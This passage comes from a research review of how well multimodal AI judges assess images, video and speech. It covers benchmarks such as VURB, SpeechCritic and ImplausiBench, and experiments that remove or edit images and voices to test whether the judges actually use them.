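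Wei and colleagues also built a benchmark, VURB, with 2,100 pairs of responses about 440 videos up to an hour long. All the responses include long reasoning. The preferred response is the one with the correct final answer, so the benchmark measures agreement with an answer key and has no human preference rate to compare against. Three people checked the responses and removed those whose reasoning conflicted with their answer. The responses in a pair differ in length by no more than 25%, which keeps judges from just choosing the longer one.

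On VURB, GPT-5.2 scored 62.9% and VideoDRM scored 63.8%, while most open models scored below 55%. Wei and colleagues compare these results with a 50% chance level, but chance is lower for most of the judges, which compare two responses. Such a judge votes eight times, with the order shuffled at random, and a four-to-four tie counts as wrong, so guessing on every vote would score about 36%. The open models are therefore further above chance than they seem. Chance is 50% for VideoDRM because it scores each response separately, so its narrow lead over GPT-5.2 is little evidence that it is the better judge.

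The judges also receive only some of a long video's frames. VideoDRM receives at most 180, or one every 20 seconds for an hour-long video. VURB doesn't separate errors caused by missing frames from errors in reading the frames or following the argument.

VideoGen-RewardBench is a large benchmark for generated video, with 26,500 human-labeled pairs. People rank the videos on several criteria, including overall quality, so the labels reflect taste as well as visible mistakes.

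### Generated speech

In most speech benchmarks, the judge receives two recordings of the same text and tries to pick the one that listeners preferred. The words are identical, so the judge has to compare the voices.

*REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human listeners on two sets of paired Chinese recordings. The first set has 400 pairs with fairly obvious differences, such as missing sounds or an unstable voice. The second has 207 pairs from four strong speech generators, with subtler differences, such as where the speaker pauses or which words get emphasis. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with listeners on 79.8% of the first set and 67.3% of the second. For a judge that Song and colleagues trained, agreement fell from 84.4% to 65.4%.

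Ten listeners heard each subtle pair, and the researchers kept a pair if at least seven agreed. When the vote is seven to three, a randomly chosen listener from the panel matches the majority only 70% of the time. The judges' scores of about 67% may therefore be closer to an individual listener's accuracy than they appear, depending on how many votes were this close.

*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human listeners on 290 test items, each with an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. Judges and listeners chose the better version, considering voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and sound quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eight models tested without special training, agreed with the majority of three listeners on 71.3% of the pairs. Individual listeners from the panel agreed with the majority 85.8% of the time, though this figure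 is somewhat inflated because each listener's own vote counts towards the majority.

Gemini also reported differences that listeners didn't. When asked about one quality at a time, listeners called the two versions equal 55% of the time, while Gemini did so only 20% of the time. Gemini might sometimes detect differences that people miss, but Huo and colleagues also found that its explanations could contain unsupported claims about the sound. A benchmark that only asks which recording is better can't show how often a judge reports differences that listeners don't.

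Results for speech with several people talking are harder to compare across benchmarks. In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), an automated judge's agreement with individual annotators was 65% to 73%, depending on which quality they were rating, and its agreement with the annotators' consensus was 66% to 82%. These scores include half a point when only the judge or only the person called a tie, so they aren't equivalent to accuracy on forced choices.

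### Agreement without looking

Models that perceive well also tend to write well, so a judge can often agree with people just by picking the better-written answer. If the accurate caption is the more detailed one in 70 out of 100 pairs, a judge that always picks the more detailed caption scores 70% without using the images. Evaluators can distinguish this judge from one that uses the images only by removing or changing them.

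Some benchmarks remove the most obvious cues. VURB controls for length, and MMRB2's reasoning task balances responses with and without pictures. Neither removes differences in tone, confidence or style. *SDiaReward* (2026), on spoken dialogue, instead includes a synthetic-speech detector among the judges it tests. If such a detector did well, a judge might score highly just by identifying which recording sounded artificial.

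Better scores after training are hard to interpret for the same reason. Wei and colleagues didn't change the vision encoder when they trained VideoDRM, so a better encoder can't explain its gains on VURB. VideoDRM may have learned to make better use of the encoder's output. It may also have learned what correct answers sound like, especially since the two Qwen models that wrote its training answers also wrote some of VURB's. It's similarly unclear whether MJ1 made its large gain by learning to check images or to recognize the kinds of response people choose.

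Judges of generated images can rely on features that stop being useful as generators improve. In the comparison by Kan and colleagues, HPSv2, an older reward model trained on human choices, scored 68.8% on GenAI-Bench, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 65.8%. But on MMRB2's text-to-image task, HPSv2 scored 55.0% and Sonnet 70.8%. Hu and colleagues suggest that older reward models do badly on MMRB2 because they learned from the images of earlier generators. An unchanged reward model can therefore become less reliable if developers use it to train a newer generator.

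### The pairs that filtering removes

Benchmark builders have a good reason to drop pairs that people disagree on, because the label may reflect little more than chance or personal taste. But people also disagree when a difference is hard to see or hear, and dropping those pairs makes judges look more reliable than they are.

Huo and colleagues kept the pairs on which listeners disagreed, which makes it easy to measure how much dropping them would raise a judge's score. Listeners split two to one on about four in ten of the test pairs. A small judge they trained scored 81.8% on the unanimous pairs and 52.2% on the split ones, for an overall accuracy of 69.5%. Keeping only the unanimous pairs would have raised its score by about 12 percentage points.

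Kan and colleagues made a similar change to GenAI-Bench. Three experts relabelled its pairs, and the researchers kept only those where all three agreed with the original label. Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 65.8% to 75.3% and GPT-5.4's from 64.2% to 74.2%. Part of this increase is a real correction, because some of the original pairs had wrong labels or mismatched images. The rest probably comes from removing pairs that were hard or a matter of taste, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

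MMRB2 also excludes some pairs that many judges get wrong. The nine models' consensus contradicted the human label on 10.5% of the pairs that MMRB2's screening would drop as easy. People may have mislabeled some of these, particularly if they missed a detail that the models caught.

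## Experiments that alter the image or the answer

The simplest way to test whether a judge uses an image is to remove it. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, using judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. They measured each judge's accuracy first with the image and then with only the question and the two answers.

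The image made little difference to scores. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark from 2024, GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.9% with it and 64.9% without. An older open model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, scored one point higher without the image. On VL-RewardBench, scores were two to four points higher with the image.

### Informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues found that judges tend to choose the more informative answer, meaning the one that adds more explanations, facts or examples to a minimal reply. In one case, the judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer is that the image doesn't show the name, and the other is a name that is supposedly visible on a bench. The judge prefers the second answer, although no name is visible. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the name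 couldn't be determined from the image.

To measure this preference, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without access to the image. *Informativeness bias* is a judge's accuracy on the pairs in which people preferred that answer minus its accuracy on the pairs in which people preferred the other one. The table shows both accuracies on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Judge | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
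|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns, so GPT-4o did much worse than guessing on the second group. Its overall score still looks respectable because only 32% of the pairs belong to that group. If half the pairs belonged to it, GPT-4o would score about 56%.

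These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgments of what is informative, which seem sound, since they matched human choices on 91 of 100 pairs from one benchmark and 94 of 100 from the other. It is less clear that a visual error explains people's preference in every pair in the second group, since people can prefer a shorter answer for other reasons. As in MMRB2, the instructions also mentioned depth and level of detail, so a judge might notice a mistake and decide that the extra detail outweighs it.

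When Zou and colleagues removed the image, informativeness bias increased by up to 18.6 points. Judges were therefore using the image to reject some informative but wrong answers, which suggests that the paper's description of judges as nearly blind to images is too strong. Rejecting these answers has little effect on overall accuracy because they are a minority of the benchmark.

Length explains only part of the bias. The researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and kept only the pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than five words. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini's from 40.6 to 33.7. A judge that prefers detail may therefore still score well on a benchmark that controls for length, as VURB does.

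The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections into one reference and compare the original answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. On the pairs where the less informative answer was better, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below chance. When the judge instead wrote a reference without using the two answers, GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell slightly because it began to penalize correct details that the reference didn't mention.

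BIRCH takes about twice as long as ordinary judging, and it depends on the judge's own perception. In one failure, one answer gave a figure as 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million, and the judge left the wrong figure in its reference. LLaVA-1.6-34B, which has weaker vision, gained less than three points from BIRCH.

### Whether the content of the image matters

Removing an image also changes the input in a way unrelated to what the image shows. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, tested this with 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kick the bucket", which can be literal or figurative. They told thirteen models to ignore any image and choose one of four labels for how literal each phrase was. Some images showed the phrase's meaning in its sentence, and others showed the opposite meaning.

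Adding an image with the right meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one with the wrong meaning changed 19.4%. For comparison, deleting the instruction to ignore the image but keeping the image changed 11.6%. The labels still agreed with people's about 54% of the time in every condition, because the changes for the better and the worse roughly cancelled out.

A small change in accuracy is weak evidence that a judge ignores images. Suppose adding the image changes a judge's verdict on 30 of 100 pairs, correcting 15 verdicts and making 15 others wrong. Accuracy stays the same, even though the image affected almost a third of the verdicts.

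The content of the image had some effect on the judge's label, although Omar and colleagues conclude that only the presence of an image matters. The two images led to different labels 17.1% of the time, which wouldn't happen if content had no effect. But the effect wasn't a sensible one, since only 37% of those differences went towards the meaning that the misleading image showed.

Khanbayov and Kurban compared the effects of replacing the original image with a blank one and with an image from another test item. Four commercial judges changed their verdicts on 77% of items when the image was blank and on 57% when it was the wrong image. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a much larger gap, with 90% for blank images and 33% for wrong ones. Four general-purpose open models changed their verdicts less often for blank images (24%) than for wrong ones (41%). A judge that reacts strongly to a blank image may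 only be responding to missing input, so the researchers don't treat that reaction as a measure of grounding.

### Planting a false detail in a correct answer

Another approach changes the answer instead of the image. Park and colleagues start with an answer whose result is known to be correct and have a model list three to six details visible in the image that are relevant to the question. The model then rewrites the answer with one or a few of those details changed. For example, it might change a count of six objects to five and use the new number in the rest of the reasoning. A program discards altered versions that still reach the right result.

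A good judge should score the original higher. Park and colleagues call failing to do so *perceptual judgment bias*. The table uses the separate visual question described earlier to divide the errors into the bias's two modes, misperception and following the answer's text.

| Judge | All errors | Also misread the detail | Read the detail correctly when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
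| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge | 14.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Flex-Judge learned to judge from text alone, and Perception-Judge is a version that Park and colleagues trained further. In their conference slides, they conclude that following the answer's text is a bigger problem than misperception. Their results show that following the text is common, but it is less certain that it is the bigger problem. A model that can't count a dog's legs may still reply "four" and be right, and each such reply moves an error from the misreading column to the last one. A direct question also identifies the detail to check, whereas a judge has to find the false detail among many true ones.

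Judges caught errors in reasoning more easily than visual errors. When an altered answer contained both a visual mistake and a logical one, the untrained judges preferred the original more than 80% of the time. When it contained only the visual mistake, their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. A judge with weak perception can therefore seem reliable if the bad answers in a test also contain logical mistakes.

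### Training a judge to rank altered answers

Perception-Judge was trained on about 3,000 examples, each with a correct answer, a version with a visual error and a version with both visual and logical errors. The judge scores all three, and its reward depends on the order of its scores. The reward is 1 if the correct answer scores highest and the version with both errors lowest, 2/3 if the order is one swap of adjacent answers away from that, 1/3 if it is two swaps away, and 0 if the order is reversed or the output is in the wrong format.

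This reward can be high even for a judge that notices no visual errors. Suppose a judge always ranks the answer with the logical error last but guesses the order of the other two. Its reward is 1 or 2/3 with equal probability, which averages 5/6, compared with 1/2 for random ordering. Recognizing the visual error as well would raise the average by only 1/6, although GRPO can still learn from that difference because it compares several attempts on the same example.

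Training reduced both kinds of error, and accuracy on the altered answers rose from 76.6% to 85.7%. Agreement with people rose less, from 62.3% to 64.5% on MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs without ties. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training examples per method, accuracy reached 64.1% with ordinary preference pairs and 64.8% with the altered answers and the ranking reward. Most of the gain on this benchmark could therefore come from extra training as a judge rather than from a focus on visual errors.

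Perception-Judge may also have learned to recognize text that a model has altered. Khanbayov and Kurban found such a problem in their own test, which used maps with one US state highlighted and asked for the state's capital. Judges without the map found the false answer almost every time. The false capital was usually missing from the multiple-choice options, so judges could reject it without knowing which state was highlighted. After they fixed this, judges without the map succeeded between 36% and 64% of the time, but only 22 of the 48 items remained.

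### Writing down observations first

Kumar and colleagues try to make their judge, MJ1, use the image by changing the order of its steps. Models tend to pay less attention to an image as they write more text, and judges usually give their scores at the end. MJ1 therefore describes the images first. It then lists the claims in each response, checks them against its descriptions, compares the responses on a set of criteria and gives its scores.

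The researchers first tried these instructions on the untrained Qwen3-VL model, using 500 pairs from each of two MMRB2 tasks. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. The gain on reasoning is small enough that chance could explain it. Because the model has both responses in its input before it describes anything, a false claim in a response could also influence the description that the model later uses to check that claim.

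The judge's training adds a reward for consistency. A program swaps the two responses, makes the same swap in the judge's notes, and has the judge redo its evaluation and scores. The judge earns the reward if it still prefers the same response. Before the researchers added this reward, the judge chose the first response about twice as often as the second. Afterwards, it chose the two almost equally often.

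Kumar and colleagues argue that the consistency reward also encourages grounding. When they tested the untrained model, consistency was highest with the real images, lower with a blank grey square and lowest with images from other items. Accuracy was close to chance with both the blank and the wrong images. This differs sharply from Zou and colleagues' result, but half of the pairs in this test require the judge to choose the better of two edited images, which it can't do without seeing them.

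However, the reward doesn't measure whether a verdict changes when the image does. A judge that always prefers the more detailed response would pass the swap test perfectly, because it would choose the same response in either order. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the related possibility of "consistency theater", in which a judge writes coherent notes that have nothing to do with the image. The reward seems to fix position bias, but that doesn't show how much MJ1's verdicts depend on the image.

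### Editing the image to make a false claim true

Khanbayov and Kurban test that dependence by keeping the answer fixed and editing the image. For example, if the tallest bar in a chart is red and the answer says it is blue, a judge should reject the answer. They then edit the chart to make the bar blue, and a judge that uses the image should now accept the same answer.

Some judges change their verdicts for no good reason, so the researchers also re-encode the original image without changing what it shows. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the share of verdicts that change under the real edit minus the share that change under the re-encoding. The score is 0 for a judge that ignores the image and 1 for a judge that is always right.

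A low score is ambiguous, because a judge that looks at the chart but doesn't notice the new colour will also keep its verdict. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore also measure grounded-error detection (GEDR), the share of cases in which the judge, given the original image, scores a correct answer above a version with one false visual detail. Park and colleagues' test is similar. If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image should succeed at most half the time, so a clearly higher rate shows that it uses the image.

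Together, the measurements give an estimate of how many edits the judge missed. The estimate assumes that a judge accepts a claim if and only if it matches the judge's own reading of the image.

With the original image, such a judge prefers the correct answer whenever it reads the detail correctly, so GEDR equals its reading accuracy before the edit. It rejects the false answer at first, provided that it never misreads the original as showing exactly the false value. After the edit, it accepts that answer only if it reads the new detail correctly. The share of verdicts that change under the real edit therefore equals its reading accuracy after the edit. The drop in accuracy is the share of missed edits:

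missed edits = GEDR − VGS − changes under the harmless re-encoding

Suppose a judge has a GEDR of 0.70, and its verdict changes on 0.40 of items under the real edit and 0.05 under the harmless one. Its VGS is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, and the share of missed edits is 0.70 − 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. This equals 0.70 − 0.40 because the harmless changes cancel out. In 100 charts, the judge reads the detail correctly in 70 before the edit and 40 after it.

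Strictly, this quantity is a net rate, although Khanbayov and Kurban describe it as the rate at which a judge reads the original correctly and fails on the edited version. The judge in the example might have failed on 35 edited charts whose originals it had read correctly and succeeded on five whose originals it had misread.

### Results for nine judges

The researchers applied both measurements to nine judges on four sets of images, for 36 combinations. The two larger sets have 100 charts from ChartQA and 104 items from HallusionBench. The other two have 16 bar charts from MathVista and the 22 maps from ScienceQA. People checked 50 edits from each of the larger sets and found all of them valid. The researchers dropped a fifth set, of ordinary photographs, because only 70% of its edits worked, so the results give little evidence of how judges handle photographs.

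VGS was no higher than GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations. The table gives the results for ChartQA, the only large set to which the formula for missed edits properly applies.

| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Harmless changes | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
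| InternVL3-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

VGS can be misleading on its own. InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision detected false details about as often as Qwen2.5-VL, but their verdicts followed far fewer of the edits. Ranking judges by VGS alone would place these two models well below Qwen2.5-VL, even though they may be just as good at checking answers about real, unedited charts.

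Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest averages over the four sets, with a VGS of 0.70 and a GEDR of 0.87. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.46 and 0.65. Both models averaged 0.14 for missed edits, so the newer model seems to have improved about equally at reading original and edited images. Because the other eight judges are older than Gemini 3.5 Flash, the results may understate what current models can do.

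To see how often VGS alone would mislead, Khanbayov and Kurban imagined an auditor who rejects any judge with a VGS below 0.20 for not using the image. They call a rejection a false alarm if the judge's GEDR is above 0.50, and they count six false alarms among the 36 combinations. They recommend always reporting the two scores together. GEDR requires no edited images and applies to the kind of image the judge will receive in normal use.

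### How well the false alarms hold up

Four of the six false alarms have GEDR values between 0.51 and 0.58. With at most 104 items, a judge that ignored the image could score that high by chance. The limit of 0.50 also assumes that the text contains no clues, but one judge without images reached 0.64 on the maps. Only two of the six exceed 0.64: Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench (0.71) and Llama-3.2-Vision on the maps (1.00). Claude's VGS on HallusionBench was 0.19 (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27), which already showed some use of the image.

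The most striking case is Llama's result on the maps, where it detected the false detail in all 22 items but had a VGS of 0. That score wrongly implies that Llama missed every edit. Its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10 when the map changed, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off between accepting and rejecting an answer. Llama's perfect GEDR also suggests that it used the map, so the VGS of 0 does seem to be a false alarm, but one caused by the scoring rule.

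The same problem could affect other results, because VGS and GEDR treat scores differently. Suppose the cut-off is 6, and a judge raises an answer's score from 2 to 5 after an edit. VGS counts no change because both scores are below the cut-off, but a three-point difference between two answers would count as a detection in GEDR. Some of the gap between VGS and GEDR may therefore come from the cut-off, even where the judge noticed the edit.

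Strict cut-offs can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on image sequences from simple simulated worlds, in which an agent might have to open doors in order. Each successful sequence had a counterpart in which a small change to the world made the same actions fail. GPT-5.4 accepted only 6% of the successes. Its verdicts were the same whether it received the frames separately or combined into one image, mainly because it called almost everything a failure. GPT-4o accepted 78% of the successes from separate frames and 28% from the combined image. These percentages are rough because they seem to come from fewer than 20 sequences per judge, but they show why a test needs changes that should alter the verdict as well as changes that shouldn't.

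The formula for missed edits also fails when a detail has only two possible values, as in HallusionBench and the MathVista charts. If the right answer is "no", a judge that misreads the image must read it as "yes", which is the false claim. It then accepts the claim before the edit, and if it reads the edited image correctly, it accepts the claim again, so its verdict doesn't change.

Suppose a judge reads 70 of 100 yes-or-no items correctly before the edit and 70 after it. Its accuracy hasn't fallen, but between 40 and 100 of its verdicts will change, depending on which items it misreads. The formula would put missed edits anywhere from 0.30 to −0.30, when the true net figure is 0. This problem affects half of the 36 combinations, although a GEDR well above 0.50 still shows that a judge uses the image.

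The remaining combinations come from ChartQA and the 22 maps, so most of the usable evidence about missed edits comes from 100 charts. Khanbayov and Kurban did check their theory with one prediction, which they wrote down before testing another model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They correctly predicted that its VGS would not exceed its GEDR on any of the four sets.

A further experiment gave less support to their explanation. If judges miss edits because the changes are hard to see, their verdicts should follow large changes more often than small ones. The researchers changed the height of a bar in the ChartQA images by different amounts. Three of the four judges showed no such trend, and the fourth showed only a tiny one. These judges may have seen the larger changes and failed to use them, or the cut-off may have hidden their response.

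### Whether either score predicts bad choices

Khanbayov and Kurban also gave eight of the judges several candidate answers for each item and recorded how often each judge preferred an answer with a false visual claim. On ChartQA, the rate ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 71% for Llama-3.2-Vision.

Neither score reliably predicted these rates. VGS had no correlation with them on ChartQA and a correlation of −0.42 on the maps. For GEDR the correlations were 0.60 and −0.66, so judges that detected more errors tended to make worse choices on the charts and better ones on the maps. With only eight judges, both GEDR correlations could be due to chance.

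Claude is the clearest exception to the expected pattern. It had the lowest GEDR on ChartQA, detecting 21% of the false details, but made the fewest bad choices. The researchers suggest that it often did not distinguish between answers, which can leave the correct one ranked first even when the judge has detected nothing. VisualPRM, a model trained to judge steps of visual reasoning, had the second-highest VGS on the charts but preferred a false answer 42% of the time.

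## Experiments on judges of speech and video

Researchers can keep every word of a recording the same and change only the speaker's voice, so that a judge relying on the transcript can't tell the two versions apart. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) uses this method to test audio-language models, which take sound and text as input, as judges of voice assistants. A good assistant should answer an angry user and a sad user differently, even if both say the same thing.

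### The same words in two voices

Each test item has one transcript, two recordings of it spoken with different emotions, and two spoken replies, one suited to each recording. The judge receives one recording and both replies, and must pick the reply that fits the recording. Each item appears twice, once with each recording, so a judge that always prefers the same reply scores 50%.

Some items are single utterances and others are conversations of about ten turns. In one conversation, a cheerful user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant, and the assistant can't find one. The user then asks about Chinese food and hotels, including whether one hotel has clean bathrooms. The assistant says guests disagree. In one version, the user sounds frazzled from the request for Chinese food onwards, so the assistant should apologize about the seafood. In the other, the user stays cheerful until the last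 turn, so the assistant should apologize for its unclear answer about the bathrooms.

The researchers also used an easier format, matching, in which the judge receives both recordings and both replies and pairs each reply with its recording. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Judge | Utterance, one recording | Utterance, matching | Conversation, one recording | Conversation, matching |
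|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| Median person | 63 | not tested | 90 | not tested |

These scores come from prompts with hints. The hint for utterances was to focus only on tone of voice, and the hint for conversations was to look for the moment when the tone changed and what caused it. Without the hint, Gemini-3-Pro's score fell from 65.3% to 55.2%.

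On single utterances, Gemini-3-Pro did about as well as a typical listener. The seven students who took this test scored between 54% and 72%, while one of the paper's authors got all 25 of their items right. Judging a stranger's tone from one short clip seems to be hard. On conversations, all five listeners scored above 87%, while no model did much better than guessing. The listeners could also read a transcript, but giving the models one made little difference.

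### Why matching is easier

Miller and colleagues conclude from the gap between the formats that judges have an ability they fail to use when they receive one recording. Some of the gap has a simpler explanation, since comparing two recordings helps anyone who hears tone imperfectly. In the standard model of signal detection, the listener's impression of each recording includes random, normally distributed noise. If d is the distance between the two emotions relative to that noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an unbiased listener's accuracy is

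one recording: Φ(d/2)  matching: Φ(d/√2)

An accuracy of 91% at matching gives d ≈ 1.9, which corresponds to about 83% with one recording. This drop of about 8 points would explain about a third of the gap between 91% and Gemini-3-Pro's score of 65.3%.

A preference for one of the replies could explain much of the rest. Suppose a judge likes the more sympathetic reply whatever the user's tone. It gets one of the two recordings right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. In matching, it has to use both replies, so the preference cancels out. Miller and colleagues used a language model to rate the replies from 1 to 5 and check that the two were of similar quality. But the median difference within a pair was one point for both relevance and naturalness, so a judge could still have preferred one reply.

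### Passing the parts and failing the whole

To find out where judges go wrong, the researchers split the task into two simpler probes. In the perception probe, the judge hears the recording and chooses between two emotion labels. In the reply probe, it reads the transcript, with the correct emotion written beside it, and chooses a reply. The third test is the original task, judging from the recording.

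On single utterances, GPT-4o scored 59.0% on the perception probe and 92.6% on the reply probe, so its main problem is recognizing the emotion. Gemini-3-Pro scored 76.5% and 96.6%, but it still chose the wrong reply from the recording on 26% of the items where it passed both probes. Miller and colleagues call this a *Potemkin failure*. It resembles the failure of the image judges that read a detail correctly when asked but left it out of the verdict.

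However, lucky guesses would produce some of these failures. A model that knows the emotion in 53% of cases and guesses between two names in the rest scores 76.5%, and about 31% of its correct answers are guesses. If it also guessed the reply for those items, it would get half of them wrong, a failure rate of about 15% even if it had no problem combining the steps. More than half of the observed 26% could therefore come from guessing.

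Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence that the judges combine the steps badly. The researchers had each judge name the emotion, then gave it that answer as text, along with the transcript, and asked for a reply. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 74.3%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's from 60.1% to 78.4%. Better hearing can't explain the gain, because the judges relied on their own, sometimes mistaken, reading of the emotion. Developers could use the same two steps with a real judge if they know in advance that emotion is what matters.

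In the conversations, much of the difficulty for the best models lies in working out which event upset the user, rather than in recognizing emotions. Gemini-3-Pro named the right emotion for 88.9% of the user's turns. But even with every emotion written into the transcript, it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, and GPT-4o was close to guessing at 52.3%. The length of the conversation seems to matter less. On an earlier set of conversations, in which the last turn was enough to identify the right reply, Gemini-3-Pro scored 77.6% with one recording.

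Speech software produced most of the recordings, so the artificial voices might have confused the judges. To check this, Miller and colleagues replaced the synthetic utterances with the original recordings of human speakers. For each model, they compared how often each of the eight possible combinations of passing and failing occurred with synthetic and with human speech. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.9 for every model. Artificial voices are therefore an unlikely explanation for the results on single utterances, but the check didn't include the long conversations.

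### Listening or transcribing

In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the emotion in short recordings. Some recordings have neutral words, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken in an emotional voice. From the sound alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 34.9% of these emotions and Qwen2.5-Omni 34.0%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. When Qwen2.5-Omni received the transcript as well as the sound, its accuracy fell to 19.8%, apparently because the neutral words outweighed the voice. Adding the transcript helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a little.

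Models did worst on laughs, sighs and other sounds without words. No model scored above 22.7% on these, less than the 32.6% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

Chen and colleagues show that words influence audio models too much, and conclude that the models largely transcribe. But a model that only transcribed could not have scored 34.9% on neutral sentences. It is hard to say how poor that score is, because the paper doesn't report how people scored on the same questions. Even when words and voice expressed the same emotion, the best model scored only 43.1%, so some of the labels may be hard for anyone to guess.

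*AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested judging more directly, on pairs of recordings. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o Audio scored 46.0% at deciding whether two pronunciations of a word matched and 46.9% at deciding which speaker was faster, both close to chance. Two human annotators averaged 69.5% and 77.8% on the same two tasks. The model did much better at picking the recording with better sound quality or more natural speech. On a set of synthetic English speech, it scored 70.5% and the annotators scored 71.0%.

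Joining the two recordings into a single audio file raised accuracy on pronunciation from 46.0% to 66.0%. The words and sounds were the same, so the model had been failing to compare information it could extract. With the same change, accuracy on speaking rate was only 54.2%.

Audio judges are much better at ranking whole systems. Manakul and colleagues collected 508 human judgments of 13 voice assistants' responses to instructions that could involve accents, emotion or whistling. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings correlated with the human rankings at up to 0.91. On spoken versions of ordinary chatbot answers, where people had judged only the content, GPT-4o Audio reached 0.93. It kept most of its verdicts even when background noise was almost as loud as the speech.

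An audio judge can rank systems accurately even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong, because errors that don't favour any one system average out. This makes audio judges useful for comparing finished systems. Training needs a score for each reply, so accuracy on individual pairs matters more there.

### Judges that rarely call a tie

Results on speaking rate vary widely between tests. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o Audio picked the recording with the requested speed 77.6% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.9% and humans 91.0%. Jeon and colleagues used the same sentence in both recordings, with speakers whose pace was labelled as different. Manakul and colleagues measured the pace of ordinary readings, where the differences may have been much smaller.

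The benchmark also covers style, emphasis, age and gender, and for these it includes pairs in which the two recordings are equally suitable, so the right verdict is a tie. When one recording had the better style, such as whispering on request, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 79.0% of the time and people chose it 86.0% of the time. When the pair was a tie, people recognized this in 85.3% of cases, Gemini in 18.0% and GPT-4o Audio in 3.8%. Huo and colleagues found the same tendency to miss ties in comparisons of translated speech.

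Jeon and colleagues also argue that judges rely on words when judging style. Gemini's accuracy was 83.8% when both recordings had the same words and 36.6% when the words differed, while people did equally well on both. But ties seem to account for most of this drop. The published scores of all five models are almost exactly what they would be if every tied pair in the style test had different words. On that assumption, when one recording was better, Gemini's accuracy was about 84% with the same words and 74% with different words, and GPT-4o Audio did slightly better with different words. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that judges invent differences between tied recordings than that they rely on words.

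Most of these speech experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may hear tone better.

### Real videos and impossible ones

Generated videos often contain impossible events, such as a cup passing through a table. A judge can seem to detect these events without watching the video if the wording of the question reveals the answer. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in an earlier benchmark, Impossible Videos. GPT-4o answered 51.2% of the benchmark's physics questions correctly without seeing any video, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

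Their own benchmark, ImplausiBench, has 150 real videos and 150 generated ones. Each generated video starts from the first frame of a real one, and the researchers kept generating until the result clearly broke the laws of physics. Both videos in a pair share one question with seven options, and the right answer depends on which video the model is shown. Three options describe plausible events, three describe implausible ones, and the last is "None of the above".

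The researchers then had language models answer the questions without the video and rewrote the options whenever the wording helped the models. On the final version, GPT-4o scored about 22% without the video, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The wording still helps somewhat, but much less than before.

For the main results, the models answered an open question about whether the events looked real or implausible, and why, without seeing the options. People who had watched the video marked each answer right or wrong, and the table gives the percentage marked right.

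| Model | Generated videos | Real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18.7 | 96.7 |
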